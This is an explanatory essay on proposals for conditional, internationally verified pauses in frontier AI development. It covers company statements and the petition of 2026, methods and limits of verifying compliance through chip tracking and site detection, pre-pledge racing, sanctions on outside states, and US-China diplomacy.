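In June, Anthropic published a post warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. According to Nolan, this meant that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. This participation condition is vague because Anthropic didn't specify which companies would have to stop or who would decide whether the condition had been met. Anthropic also didn't promise to pause, but only predicted that it would.

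Alaga and Schuett's earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a more definite design. Whenever a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause some of its work, other developers would pause related work, and all of them would resume only once they had met agreed safety standards. Because a failed test would trigger the pause, they would not need to negotiate again each time a dangerous model appeared.

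The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed in July. Its text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei signed. The modest request helped it attract wide support, but Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was "softpedaling" and that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" understate the danger.

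Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), which may make it harder to secure the Chinese participation that the plan eventually needs.

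On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still described pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, he posted in support of a verifiable global freeze with China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considered China's agreement very unlikely but worth seeking, and that he thought a global slowdown more realistic. The two statements can be partly reconciled, because one of his reasons for opposing a pause was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verified freeze that included China would remove that concern. His other objection, that a pause would delay AI's benefits, would remain.

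### Whether the companies' statements are worth anything

Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Even before the June post, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used safety rules to hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Nolan also notes that the June post appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing, and that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype.

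The charge of regulatory capture applies less to a conditional pause than to rules that burden only smaller companies, because Anthropic would have to stop too. But a pause would preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is ahead. A company also loses little by offering to stop on a condition that its own chief executive thinks will almost certainly not be met.

Anthropic's unilateral actions are better evidence. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls this delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors. These steps slow Anthropic down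 even if no rival copies them. But they are small compared with a real pause, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race.

Supporters reply that even a statement that is easy to make can be useful if it creates demand for verification. A company that says it would stop if others verifiably stopped has conceded that stopping might be right, and it can no longer easily oppose work on verification. The petition has already had some of this effect. A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites it and recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technology. Companies that mean what they say could pay for some of this research and let inspectors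 test their methods in the companies' data centres.

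## Whether compliance could be verified and the race would slow

Sceptics expect some states to sign a pause and go on training in secret, because training is hard to detect. Satellites can find a missile silo because it is a large, fixed structure with a single purpose, but a data centre can look like a warehouse, and the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. They add that algorithms keep improving, so a secret project needs fewer chips each year. A government that paused honestly could lose its lead to one that cheated or never joined.

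If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a secret programme that went undetected for a year could change who was ahead.

### How big a secret project has to be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how visible data centres of different sizes would be. They measure size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The last two columns below add how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits on training, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would set it at 10²⁷ FLOP.

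| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

A low limit is thus much harder to police than a high one. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but inspectors can only monitor clusters they know about.

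A high limit is easier to check but gets weaker over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in less than four months. The sceptics are therefore right that better algorithms weaken a limit, although a secret team would have to discover the improvements itself or learn them from others.

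### Following the chips

Verification could start with sales and customs records, because few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Treaty members could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips, and members could halt production if tracking failed.

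The records are less useful for finding chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's survey of the largest data centres located only 15% of the total.

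Customs officers also miss smuggled chips and chips that never cross a border, and the number of the latter may grow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind, but a treaty would still need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as records from Taiwan.

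### Looking for hidden sites

Satellite monitoring works well on large sites and requires nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below. The large ones are recognisable by their cooling equipment. But the classifier's result comes from a single small test, and it is weak evidence about sites that a government has tried to disguise.

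Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays the same day and night. Data centres have this pattern, but so do refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines (the United States alone has at least 137 such mines). Investigators looking for a 10 MW site might have a manageable list of candidates, but for a 0.1 MW site they would have to search among millions of ordinary businesses. They would also need the power company's records, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify.

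Whistleblowers and spies can find what these methods miss, especially at big sites with many employees. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 could reach even the higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

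### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, watch them with tamper-proof cameras and rerun part of a declared job to check the result. If they still have doubts, their last resort is to have the power cut off, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable because all the chips are in one place. Inspectors could start with today's tools, but they would need a legal right to enter, and they might learn commercial or military secrets. Their paper doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is probably the hardest part politically.

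Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, so their reports could reveal a customer preparing a large training run. A customer could evade detection by splitting the work among several renters. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which ten customers could cover by each renting 100 chips for a month, if they could coordinate the training across separate sites. The reports also miss companies that train in their own data centres, and their accuracy depends on the provider's honesty. Providers already keep billing records, so the main thing missing is an agreement to share and compare them across borders.

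Devices on the chips could limit what the chips do or shut them down when a licence expires. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these designs as unfinished, and many older chips lack the security features the designs depend on. Devices placed near the chips avoid some of these problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps that record the traffic between chips and sensors that measure their power use. Inspectors could compare the logs with what the operator says it is running.

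*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that they could serve users but could not easily train a large model together. Existing technology could probably do this. But developers may get better at training over slow connections, and then even sites with a few hundred chips would need monitoring. Some checks also depend on models gaining their abilities mostly in one long initial training run, but developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which can look more like ordinary use.

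### Why a ban on research is harder to check

A large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work, but research can be done by a few people running a small experiment. The same experiment might make a permitted product cheaper to run or help someone build a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to judge its purpose as well as its size.

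The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside organisations and protecting whistleblowers. These checks might deter a large laboratory from running a forbidden programme, but they would probably miss a small team that kept quiet. They will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

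A treaty without research limits would be easier to verify at first, but as algorithms improved, countries would have to keep lowering its cap into the range where hidden sites are hardest to find.

### How much detection is enough

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the United States and China need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which early warning signs would trigger a slowdown, even if they distrust each other and disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

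The five-state example from earlier shows what "enough" could mean. A state that races in secret gets 4 instead of 2. If the others catch it and start racing again, everyone gets 0, so a state gains by cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below one-half. If the others also impose sanctions that lower the cheat's payoff by 4, any chance of getting caught above one-quarter is enough to deter it. Several mediocre checks could together reach that level. Three independent methods, each with a 40% chance of finding a secret site, would have a 78% chance between them, though a state that was good at hiding from one might be good at hiding from all three.

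The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises steeply with the value of a secret lead. A government that valued a secret lead in superintelligence at 20 rather than 4 would comply only if it thought it had a 90% chance of getting caught, unless it also feared sanctions. Other states must also catch the cheat in time, since neither sanctions nor a renewed race would help much once someone had lost control of a superintelligent system. Wagman's argument therefore works best for a pause that begins well before the danger point, when a successful cheat would gain less and the others would still have time to respond.

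### Racing before the pledge takes effect

Even a perfectly verified pause could make the race worse before it takes effect. A pause tends to freeze each country's position, so a government that expects one in a year has a reason to be as far ahead as possible by then. It might buy more chips, or hurry its largest training runs and leave less time for safety tests. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so a model finished the day before the deadline would be much more valuable than one finished the day after.

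Something similar happened with nuclear tests. France conducted its last series in 1995 and 1996, and China conducted its last test in July 1996, less than two months before the test-ban treaty opened for signature.

A danger condition makes a final sprint harder to plan because no one knows when the pause will begin. But a sprint also brings the dangerous systems closer, and a developer that expected the testers to stop it soon might hide its best results from them.

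Drafters could reduce the problem by applying the limits to any model trained after an earlier date, such as the day negotiations began. A company would then gain little from rushing to train a model that it could not use once the treaty took effect. A freeze on new chip clusters could also apply provisionally from signature. Both measures require governments to accept some restraint before they know whether others will join, which a participation condition is meant to avoid.

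### Restraining states that stay outside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a single reckless project outside its proposed agreement could cancel out everyone else's caution. But such a project would need chips, and the team thinks an outsider could hardly produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, along with Taiwan and the Netherlands. The coalition would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chip-making equipment and would bar them from renting its computers, while their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

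Members would offer outsiders access to supervised computing for permitted uses, and poorer countries would get technical help. States that refused would face trade restrictions. If one moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition might destroy the hardware.

This would be expensive, especially for the first members, who would have the most non-members to monitor. Companies in member states would face foreign competitors with fewer restrictions. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work could be arrested, a serious limit on their freedom. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

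The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that seek forbidden technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The treaty system survived that failure, whereas MIRI believes that one superintelligent system could kill everyone. The comparison is somewhat encouraging in one respect, because frontier chips are harder for a country to make alone than a simple nuclear bomb. Using force to stop a violator would be risky, since an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A government that expected an attack might also hide its chips or rush to finish its work first.

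The coalition argument is fairly convincing when the holdouts are small countries, but much weaker when the holdout is the United States or China. Without the United States, the coalition would lack the companies that design most AI chips, and without China it would be trying to restrain a nuclear power with its own chip industry.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China have talked about AI throughout 2026 without agreeing to slow its development. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI, while the United States initially made no similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September they agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"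 dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

That summit came shortly after Amodei's call for companies to slow down. President Trump said there that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as wanting to leave regulation "exactly where it is". Trump may not have been replying to Amodei, but his position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan. President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control during the same visit.

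Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Before the trip, he had said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

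Other governments have made slightly stronger written commitments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. None of these initiatives is a conditional pause, and there is no good evidence that any state has offered one.

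### Which game the two countries are in

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. If he means this literally, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States would keep racing even if China stopped. Bessent also wants American labs to keep their lead, as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

China's statements fit better with an assurance game, in which each country prefers to pause if the others do, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A country that is behind gains from a pause that stops the leader, whether or not it fears losing control of AI. Beijing also dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War script and has not publicly offered to stop its own developers.

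The incident channel shows that both governments see some shared danger, but it doesn't show which game they are in, because it requires little of them and a state in either game would want one. Their continued racing doesn't show this either, because states that distrust each other race in both games. A better test would be for one government to offer a pause with inspections of its own data centres and chip factories. A rival that mainly feared the other side's cheating should be interested, while one that wanted to win would probably refuse or demand terms that let it keep training.
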